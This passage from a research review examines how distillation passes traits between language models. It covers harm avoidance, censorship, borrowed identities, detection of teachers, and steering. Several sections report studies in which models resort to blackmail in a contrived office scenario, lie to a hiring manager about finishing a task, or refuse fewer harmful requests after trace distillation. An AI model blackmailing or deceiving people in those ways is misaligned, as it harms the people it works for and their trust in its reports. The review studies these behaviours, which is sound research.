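To find what passed the trait to the student, Tang and Yen gave both opposed teachers the same answer up to each position and compared their most likely next tokens. A divergence token is one that was the most likely next token for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. Only about 2% of tokens are divergence tokens, and most of those are ordinary words. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the other teacher's answers.

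They then retrained the students, excluding those positions from the loss. As a control, they excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random.

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

The result is convincing for Granite, whose reduced gap of 9.5 is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drop could be chance, because the reduced gap of 19.6 is still above the 18.7 from one ordinary run. A significant gap remained in both students, so the other 98% of tokens also carry some of the trait.

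The difference in harm avoidance survived paraphrasing. Each of the three student models, before any distillation, rewrote all the teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the safer one. The rewriter also affected the student. When Granite rewrote the unaltered teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose by 19 points, and when Ministral rewrote them, it fell by 15. A second model used to clean up a teacher's text can therefore also change what the student learns.

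The trait also passed to the student in on-policy distillation, which used no text written by the teacher. The gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. Both gaps are statistically significant, though much smaller than those from training on the teachers' answers.

Later preference training made the students safer, but not equally safe. After DPO on general safety data, Granite's harm avoidance was 66% when it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and 73% when it had learned from the unaltered one.

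### Exchanging answers between Gemini and Olmo

Tang and Yen planted the trait they studied, whereas the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced three traits that Gemini already had after supervised fine-tuning. Gemini expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. Removing fine-tuning examples that showed such traits had worked surprisingly badly.

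The team took the pretrained model behind Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's reasoning data. One run used the original answers from R1 and QwQ-32B. Other runs used answers to the same prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted in students trained on Gemini's answers and mostly disappeared in those trained on other models' answers, so the teacher's text was their main cause. However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. Distress fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and after that it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The pretrained model also seems to affect distress, because Olmo's base model showed much less of it after the same training.

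The team then swapped answers on small groups of prompts. The important group for blackmail was 540 prompts that led either model to play a role, and for date confusion it was 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for that group and Olmo's for all other prompts was enough to produce the trait. The trait disappeared when Olmo's answers were used for the group and Gemini's for the rest. But when the team deleted the group and kept Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts, the trait stayed almost the same.

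Deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to behave in a role-play, so it has to extrapolate from Gemini's other answers, while replacement gives it examples of different behavior. The effect of a replacement therefore doesn't show that the original 540 answers were the only source of the trait. Blackmail clearly had several sources, since using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused also raised the blackmail rate.

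### The same traits in open models

Open models reproduce some of these results. Google's Gemma-3-27B often sounds distressed under repeated criticism. A Qwen3.5-9B base model trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 of the Olmo prompts also becomes more negative than one trained on a Llama model's answers, though much less so than Gemma. The choice of teacher therefore affects distress here, unlike in the Gemini experiment. Filtering out negative answers again has little effect. The student's average distress is 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 10 with 1,011 of them removed, and 0.63 with nearly twice as many removed.

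Blackmail is harder to reproduce. Gemma-4-31B blackmails almost every time in a version of the office scenario where its goals conflict with the company's, but its Qwen3.5-9B student does so at most 1% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student proposed blackmail once in 30 tries, without carrying it out, and nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. The trait did pass to Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super, which had already been post-trained. The table gives its blackmail rate after training on different versions of Gemma's answers.

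| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers replaced with Qwen3.5-9B's | 8.7% |

This closely matches the Gemini result. Replacing 4% of the answers removed most of the increase, and deleting them removed none of it.

Students can also inherit political censorship. The assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of documented facts on topics such as the Tiananmen massacre. A Llama base model denied about 1% of those facts before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though a filter for China-related content had removed only four of the 20,000 examples. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma cut the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

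### Students that adopt a teacher's name

A student can also take on its teacher's identity from answers that never mention it. In one set of experiments, students trained on a teacher's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, excluding any that named a model or company. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model called itself Claude in 4% of replies to questions about its identity. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, it did so in 53%, compared with 3% after training on human answers. It called itself GPT in 71% of replies after training on answers from GPT-4o, but training on human answers also raised that share, from 26% to 46%.

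The most likely reason is that the base model had already learned the writing styles and names of well-known assistants during pretraining. ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Pythia, an older base model whose data contain little chatbot-written text, showed no such effect. Students also tended to give the name of an older, more widely discussed model from the teacher's family rather than the teacher's own. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what Olmo called itself.

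Style seems to be the main cue. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting, to test three assistants that had strongly adopted the Claude name. After training on the rewritten answers, two of them almost never claimed to be Claude. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of such claims still rose by 28 points, compared with 66 after training on the original answers.

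Style doesn't fully explain which model a student claims to be. In 36 combinations of teacher, imitated model and student, the student trained on answers the teacher had written in another model's style, such as Gemini imitating Claude. A classifier found that the students' writing moved 11 points towards the imitated model, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points. Their claims to be the teacher stayed 18 points above the level after training on human answers.

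This is weaker evidence for a separate identity signal than it appears, because the imitations were only partial. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still found more of the real author's style in the student's writing than of any other style. If students simply claimed to be the model whose style was dominant, the result would be the same. However, better imitations did not lead students to claim more often to be the imitated model, which suggests that visible style is only part of the cue.

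### Whether traits grow when training repeats

If students exaggerated the traits they inherited, a small quirk could grow with every generation of models trained on earlier models' output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness and a mystical tone. The researchers gave a model one trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the output of the model with the trait, and repeated the cycle. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

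The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 trials. Roe and colleagues reran one case where superstition had grown ten times with new random seeds, and it did not grow in any of the reruns. When a trait did grow, the model usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

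By contrast, traits often kept growing under continual preference training, while the text stayed fairly coherent. In this setup, each cycle continued from the previous model and rewarded that model's answers over the original's. Starting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented the growth. The concern therefore applies more to a developer who keeps updating one model on user feedback than to one who distils a new student from a finished teacher. All these experiments used datasets far smaller than those used in heavy distillation.

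A trait can last for many generations even if it doesn't grow. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B using only numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. After the initial drop, each generation lost about a tenth of the remaining share. The researchers picked the starting teachers for two of the three chains because most of those teachers' output passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

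The tenth-generation students mentioned owls only when Qwen's default system prompt was present. Without it, their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl-loving teachers, so testing behaviour under only one prompt can miss an inherited trait.

### Hidden signals, mild examples or a whole persona

Hidden statistical signals like those in the owl experiments probably explain little of how traits pass between different base models. Ministral-8B hardly responded to number sequences from a copy of itself, yet it picked up a 15-point difference in harm avoidance from the Qwen3 teachers' ordinary answers, which suggests a different mechanism. Hidden signals don't always require a shared base model, though. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and trained a Gemma student on its unrelated output, with all model names removed. After 100,000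 examples, the student ranked GPT first among its possible identities.

A simpler explanation is that the filtered data still contains traces of the trait too mild for the filter to catch. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a teacher's fondness for something such as the United Kingdom passes to students built on different base models through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. Follow-up work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data, so the filter had missed signs of it. Mild examples could also explain why Gemma's distress survives filtering. They explain the censorship result less well, because the data contained almost no text about China, unless the student generalised from Qwen's handling of politics elsewhere.

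One result counts against the third possibility, which is that the student infers a whole character from its teacher's answers and fills in the missing behaviour from that character, as the persona selection model would predict. This would explain why deleting the role-play prompts had no effect, since thousands of other answers still pointed to Gemini. But the blackmail went away when the team replaced the role-play answers, even though those other answers were still present. If the student took all its behaviour from one character, replacing 5% of the evidence shouldn't have been enough. It seems more likely that the student fills gaps from the most similar examples it has.

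Other results count against a single inherited persona. The Google DeepMind team argues that one "Gemini-ness" variable would have made distress, date confusion and blackmail rise and fall together, which they didn't. A student can also inherit its teacher's name without its views. After training on Claude's answers, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen assistant called itself Claude in 40% of replies but still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, while Claude treated the question as contested. Conversely, removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the Qwen3.5-9B student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as distressed.

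These results don't rule out looser versions of the persona account. A student might infer several partly independent characteristics of its teacher, or it might learn a mixture of characters and express different ones in different contexts. In either case, it would be hard to predict which traits a student inherits just from knowing which model taught it, so a developer would have to test each trait separately.

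## What released models show about inherited identity

Researchers in the teacher-swap experiments knew which model had written every training example, but for most released models only the developer knows this. Companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data, and a company that broke a competitor's terms of service by training on its outputs would have good reason not to say so. Outsiders can only question the finished model, most obviously by asking its name.

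### Models that give another model's name

A 2026 survey put questions such as "What is your name?" to 102 models in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. At least 36 named another model at least once in 56 replies (the write-up also gives a count of 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, at 39%.

A later survey asked 190 models eight questions in eight languages, sampling each five times, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. That share rises with the number of answers per model, so it doesn't mean that the problem had grown. A model that gives a wrong name 0.5% of the time has a 25% chance of doing so at least once in 56 replies, and an 80% chance in 320. The rate per answer is more useful. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, but less than 1% of the median model's, so a minority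 of models produced most of them.

A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence of distillation, because pretraining alone teaches a model the names of famous assistants. These errors vary by language, which fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Chatbot-written text is more likely to come from DeepSeek when it is in Chinese than when it is in English, so pretraining could explain these answers without any distillation by Anthropic. Qwen2.5 models gave no wrong names in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish, perhaps because Alibaba had trained in the right name mainly in Chinese.

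How consistently a model gives the same wrong name is somewhat more informative. When three versions of Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, none of which made up half of the total. This pattern looks more like that of a model with no settled identity than one distilled from a particular teacher.

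When Olmo 3's Instruct models get their name wrong, they consistently call themselves ChatGPT, and their public training data contain answers from GPT models. But training an Olmo 3 base model on human-written answers also made it call itself GPT more often, so we can't tell from the name alone how much of the habit came from GPT's answers.

To get past the names that developers train models to give, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used an automated tool that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to find versions that make a model contradict its official identity. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did so most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. The table gives the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model or to come from another known company.

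| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than finished ones. A simpler explanation is that a base model can continue a dialogue as any assistant it has read about, and post-training teaches it to use one name. If so, the test mostly measures how thoroughly a developer has trained the model to use its official name. A low score doesn't rule out distillation, since a developer could also replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data.

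### Using an earlier checkpoint as a reference

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ignore what a model says about itself. They measure how well it predicts text from each candidate teacher, and how much better it does so than an earlier checkpoint from the same family. For a candidate's text y, the score is

ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ_R is the average penalty per token under the earlier checkpoint and ℓ_S is the penalty under the model being tested. Suppose candidate A's text has a penalty of 0.60 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.45 under the later model, and candidate B's has 0.40 and 0.38. The later model predicts B's text better, but so did the earlier one, because B writes predictable text. The improvement is 0.15 for A and only 0.02 for B, which makes A the likelier teacher.

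Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had trained, with four candidate teachers. The method identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier checkpoint, likelihood alone picked the wrong teacher for every student of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of DeepSeek's six students and of s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's traces.

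The method was sensitive enough to detect a teacher's influence on a small student after 32 training examples. A positive result therefore doesn't show heavy distillation, because the method could identify the same teacher whether the student trained on a few dozen examples or 800,000.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. The test needs a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues set it without using any students of the teacher in question, their decisions were right in 46 of 76 cases, compared with about half for guessing. Identification also failed completely on the models trained on R1's output when the researchers had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Several companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method is least reliable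 for the closed models involved in most public accusations.

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to models with undisclosed training data. They found that the finished QwQ-32B had improved on its November 2024 preview most at predicting R1's text, by a wide margin. R1 came out between the two versions, so the Qwen team could have trained QwQ-32B on its output. Rawat and colleagues call this preliminary. If QwQ-32B was trained on R1's output, the two teachers of Olmo 3's Think model, R1 and QwQ-32B, are less independent than they appear, and so are the two sets of long traces that Wu and colleagues mixed.

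The results for other models are much less certain. The method linked R1 itself to OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview, but it used a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. For gpt-oss, the closest available reference was GPT-2 XL, a very different model.

### Kimi K3 and the allegations about Claude

Companies that sell access to a model have evidence that outsiders lack. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and similar records, not from how their models behave. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese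 AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

If the allegation is right, Moonshot collected more than four exchanges with Claude for every example DeepSeek used to train its six students. But an exchange doesn't always become a training example. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which would pass on Claude's judgments but not its wording. It also says Moonshot mainly targeted coding, data analysis and using software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Training on that material might transfer skills while giving the student few examples of how Claude talks about itself.

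Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, five months after Anthropic's statement, and users soon reported that it sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested this and found that K3 claimed to be Claude in 7 of 48 samples, while the Qwen and GPT models he used as controls never did. Most of the seven came from a single phrasing of the question, so the 15% average is a poor guide to how K3 would answer other phrasings.

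Greenblatt also wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models don't give such identifiers for themselves. Some commentators concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on logs that paired Claude's answers with the identifier. That is possible, but K3 could also have learned the identifier from public code and documentation, since it came out eight months after the identifier's date. A Claude model can't have read much about its own release, because its pretraining came first. Logs would explain better than public text why K3 produced such identifiers for Claude but not for other companies' models.

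Greenblatt also found that K3's descriptions of its values resembled Claude's, but its reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models. Reminders not to claim OpenAI as its creator appeared in K3's reasoning three times as often as reminders not to claim Anthropic. This suggests that Moonshot had trained K3 not to call itself ChatGPT. If so, K3 may claim to be Claude partly because Moonshot had done less to remove that claim.

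Evidence other than names is informal so far. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, quotes the researcher Jan Betley, who found that K3, like Claude, rated a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when the question involved investing in Anthropic. This bias is stronger evidence than a name because no developer would choose to copy it. However, it could still result from the name, if a model that identifies as Claude also favours Claude's maker. The blogger also quotes a guess by Gavin Leech that distillation from Claude accounts for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Leech attributes 3 of those 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's outputs and the rest to using leading models to grade or select other training data.

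### Telling a model that it is Claude

If a model has learned Claude as a separate character, telling it that it is Claude should bring out Claude's behaviour as well as the name. A July 2026 study tested this on three Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM 5.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K3) and four American ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B). The researchers changed the one line of the system prompt that assigned the model an identity and measured what else changed.

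Most models used the name they were given. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with another model's name, the model used the new name at least 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in all ten trials. Kimi K3 was an exception. It called itself Claude in 4 of 10 replies with no prompt, but in only 5 of 10 when told that it was Claude.

GLM 5.2 changed most. On six subjects that the Chinese government censors, it gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. Most of this shift didn't require Claude's name. Telling GLM that its developer was a Western company produced 62% to 81% uncensored answers, compared with 27% for a developer in Beijing. Qwen3-235B gave the government's position under every identity. Moonshot's service blocked 40 of the 48 requests to Kimi K3 before they reached it, so the test couldn't show how the model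 would have answered.

The researchers measured deception with five scenarios that reward a lie. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document it never received, and says only candidates who answer yes will get the job. GLM's rate of deceptive answers depended on the system prompt, as follows.

| System prompt | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Today's date only | 43% |
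| Any assistant identity, including GLM's own | 20–40% |
| "You are Claude" | 22% |

A line that gave the date and didn't mention an assistant produced more than half of the drop from 69% to 22%. Claude's name had no statistically detectable advantage over "helpful assistant". GLM seems to behave differently without context indicating that it is in use as an assistant, and Claude's name is one of many ways to supply that context.

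Kimi K3 gave deceptive answers about 1% of the time with or without Claude's name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both had similar rates, so the researchers looked for features specific to Claude by counting a few verbal habits in the answers to the deception scenarios, such as the preface "I want to be direct with you". The table gives the percentage of responses with each habit.

| | "… with you" preface | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
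|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM as Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| Kimi | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| Kimi as Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

When GLM writes as Claude, its style is distinct but partly a caricature. It says "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with about 1% for Sonnet 4.6. A student model that had learned from many of Sonnet 4.6's answers to similar questions should use the phrase about as often as Sonnet 4.6 does. GLM may instead have picked up its idea of Claude from text about Claude, from other Claude models, or from a general notion of how polite assistants talk.

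Kimi K3's style hardly changed. It used the preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, which counts against the idea that K3's default character is simply Claude. The researchers suggest that any Claude material in its training merged into a single assistant persona. The results fit equally well if K3 learned only the name, or if Moonshot used Claude mainly for coding and grading.

The tests were small, with about ten replies behind each figure for names and the same five scenarios repeated across the 120 deception trials per condition. The researchers also chose the verbal habits by hand, and another Claude model might have different ones. More seriously, the service's answers changed during the study. The replies claiming to be Claude date from 17 July. On 20 July, all ten replies to the direct question gave the name Kimi, and 40 further samples contained no Claude claims. Moonshot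 had probably corrected the name, either in the model itself or in how it was served.

A model tested through a company's service may behave differently from its published weights. In an independent audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had reasoning and an outside filter turned on, with the published weights running elsewhere without either. The results differed enough that Agarwal warns against using a single score for policy. An audit of six platforms that resell model access found that 7 of 27 combinations of platform and model didn't match the advertised model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. A company that bought "Claude" answers from such a reseller could have trained on some other model's text.

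### Whether assistants share one character

The similar behaviour of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Kimi may mean that assistants from different companies are converging on one character. In 2025, Lee and colleagues had a language model rate how closely various models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models from other developers scored between 3.63 (Llama 3.1) and 4.17 (Qwen-Max). An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than Qwen-Max.

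The score rises with distillation. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evaluation data, its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. But a strong model can also score highly without having seen GPT-4o's answers, because one of the three sets of questions is mathematics, where correct solutions naturally resemble each other. The ranking also depends on the measure. Counting shared pairs of words puts Microsoft's Phi-4 above the earlier GPT-4o and moves DeepSeek-V3 down to about the level of Llama 3.1. And because the scores come from a single period, they can't show whether models are converging over time.

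Shared goals could produce much of the similarity. Every large developer wants an assistant that is helpful and doesn't lie to get a job, so three companies' models would all show near-zero deception if each company had succeeded independently. Shared data could produce more of the similarity, since new models are trained on web text that earlier assistants wrote. Arbitrary traits, such as the bias towards Anthropic or a rare opening phrase, best distinguish distillation from these causes, because no developer would aim for them and web text rarely displays them. K3 doesn't match Claude on the verbal habits in the July study.

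Personality questionnaires are a poor guide to shared character because models can describe themselves similarly but behave differently. Kimi's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's on seven of eight traits, and GLM's matched nearly as well. But GLM gave deceptive answers in most of the scenarios where Claude gave almost none.

Their behaviour still differs considerably. With no system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers 74% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 87%, and both rates rose when the models were told they were Claude. These are older models, so newer ones may be more alike. Gemma's distress under repeated rejection is harder to attribute to a missing safeguard. It appeared in all nine conversations in which the prompt named the model Claude, and no other model showed it when told it was Gemma.

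## Steering a distilled model

Telling GLM 5.2 that it was Claude changed many of its answers, but telling Kimi K3 the same thing had little effect. There are other ways to steer a model, and one that responds well to one method can respond badly to another.

### Instructions, examples and internal directions

A prompt can steer a model with explicit instructions, such as to end a reply with a particular phrase, or with examples. To match examples, the model has to infer what kind of source produced them and adjust its probabilities to fit. For instance, a model that has read twenty of one person's survey answers should predict that person's next answer better than it would predict a stranger's. A developer can also steer the model without changing the prompt, by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Adding a vector that points from casual toward formal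 text makes the replies more formal.

Training can make a model better at following instructions but worse at matching a distribution. Suppose a prompt lists draws from an urn, 70% of them red and 30% blue, and asks for the next ball's colour. The table gives invented probabilities for two models.

| | Red | Blue | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Assistant | 98% | 1% | 1% |

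The assistant names a colour 99% of the time, as the prompt asked, while the base model does so only half the time. But when the base model names a colour, it produces each one in exactly the right proportion, whereas the assistant almost always answers red. If only the colours are counted, the average log loss is 0.61 nats for the base model and 1.39 for the assistant.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. Given only a description of a task, base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, and assistants put over 90%. The paper also measured how far each model's distribution over the valid answers alone was from the true one, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The assistant was further from the true distribution than its base model in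 20 of 21 comparisons.

### Steering by example

Sorensen and colleagues use "in-context steerability" to mean a model's ability to adapt to new evidence in the prompt. They distinguish it from the more familiar use of examples to show a model which task to do, such as giving it a few translated sentences to elicit an ability it already has. Steerability involves information the model couldn't already have, such as a stranger's survey answers.

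To measure this ability, they built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks record one person's opinions or ratings. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in one form, or random draws from a distribution. The model reads a description and some examples, and its score is the usual −log p penalty on the next output, averaged over different numbers of examples. On multiple-choice tasks, they also check whether the model's top choice is right.

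The comparison covered the base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each assistant given whichever of three prompt formats suited it best. The assistant was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants on. The penalty rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11, fell in 3 and didn't change significantly in 11.

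The assistants struggled with examples that should have overridden what they already expected, rather than with examples in general. On eight ordinary ability tests in the same format, they were more accurate than their base models in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in only 2.

The heavily distilled Qwen3-14B lost much more than the Llama assistant, though Sorensen and colleagues don't discuss distillation. But Gemma's assistant lost about as much as Qwen's, and in the bargaining games the Llama assistants had lost more than the Qwen3 ones. The results therefore show that a heavily distilled model can be hard to steer by example, but they don't establish that distillation is the cause.

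### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning trains a base model directly on this kind of task. Each training sequence contains a description followed by outputs from one source in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows. For later outputs, it does best by learning from the earlier ones. About one sequence in five omits the description, so the model also learns to work from examples alone. It sees each of the roughly 38,800 sequences only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise answers.

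The table shows results on one task that the researchers kept out of training, predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey.

| | Penalty: base | Penalty: assistant | Penalty: tuned | ECE: base | ECE: assistant | ECE: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

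The Gemma and Qwen assistants did worse than an even guess among the ten options, which would give a loss of 2.30. Yet their top choices matched the person's answer nearly as often as the base models' did (40.4% versus 42.1% for Gemma). Most of the assistants' extra loss on this task therefore comes from overconfidence, not from being worse at picking the most likely answer.

Across the held-out multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had a lower penalty than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the best calibration of the three versions in 9 of them. Their accuracy was mostly the same as the base models', and so was their penalty on free text.

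The tuned models were also better at producing many different valid answers. The researchers gave each model 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, counted the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, and averaged the results over the three families.

| | Base | Assistant | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

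An ordinary base model with three examples in its prompt gives twice as many distinct valid answers as the assistant. Much of the benefit of Spectrum Tuning is that it removes the need for those examples.

One variant started from the assistants' weights instead of the base models', and its results are the most informative for distillation. Tuning reduced the assistants' penalty on multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard tuned models. Their JS divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models tuned from the base. The test tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, so the assistants can't have just memorised the answers. These results are averages that include a heavily distilled model, and they suggest that post-training suppressed most of the assistants' predictive ability without erasing it.

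Models trained with Spectrum Tuning score about as well as base models on general ability tests, but lower than assistants with ordinary post-training. They also often ignore requirements such as "in five words".

### Instruction-following after trace distillation

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can also damage instruction-following. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared four distilled reasoning models with the chat models their developers started from. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every formatting requirement and the percentage of plainly harmful requests it refused.

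| | IFEval: before | IFEval: after | Refused: before | Refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 | 34.2 | 95.2 | 37.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 | 54.2 | 95.0 | 46.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 77.3 | 37.3 | 95.0 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student, 70B | 89.8 | 76.9 | 95.6 | 89.2 |

The paper reports that s1.1-32B's IFEval score fell by 47%, but the scores in the table give a fall of 52%. This model is a poor example of heavy distillation, because its developers fine-tuned it on only about 1,000 traces. DeepSeek trained its student on about 800 times as many examples, and that model's score fell by 14%. The two models differ in size and starting point, but the loss clearly doesn't depend only on the amount of teacher text. DeepSeek's data also included writing, role-play and other general requests, which may have helped its student keep its ability to follow instructions.

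Zhao and colleagues blame much of the loss on the reasoning itself, which deals mostly with the content of a request and leaves out its format. In one case, DeepSeek's student worked out a good five-step answer but added an extra "the" to its last sentence, which broke the required wording. They also had GPT-4o summarise each reasoning trace and made the model answer from the summary. This raised s1.1-32B's IFEval score by 60% and recovered more than half of what it had lost. The model could therefore still follow many of these instructions, although GPT-4o may have restated requirements that the original trace had left out.

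The refusal results are evidence about whether distillation fixes a model more firmly in one persona. Refusing harmful requests is one of a chat assistant's most consistent behaviors, yet three of the four students no longer refused in more than half of cases. Training on the traces seems to have weakened the assistant persona those three models already had.

### Playing a character

Reasoning can also make role-play worse. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models on six role-play benchmarks and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to lower scores on four and raise them on two. It suggests that reasoning diverts attention from the character and makes the style too formal and orderly. The experiment changed the prompt, not the training, so it shows only that a habit of reasoning could harm role-play.

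*PersonaEval* (2025) includes a distilled model, but it tests whether models can recognise which character is speaking, which is a different skill from playing one. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did only slightly better than the Qwen2.5 model used for comparison, while QwQ-32B did much better. *PersonaEval* attributes the difference to QwQ's reinforcement learning. However, the Qwen team may have trained QwQ-32B partly on R1's output, so the comparison may not fully separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning.

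Sorensen and colleagues tested how closely Qwen3-14B could match people's answers to opinion questions in international surveys. The JS divergence from those answers was 0.088 for the base model, 0.274 for the assistant and 0.090 after Spectrum Tuning. As with Psych-201, the assistant could not reason before answering.

### Simulated populations

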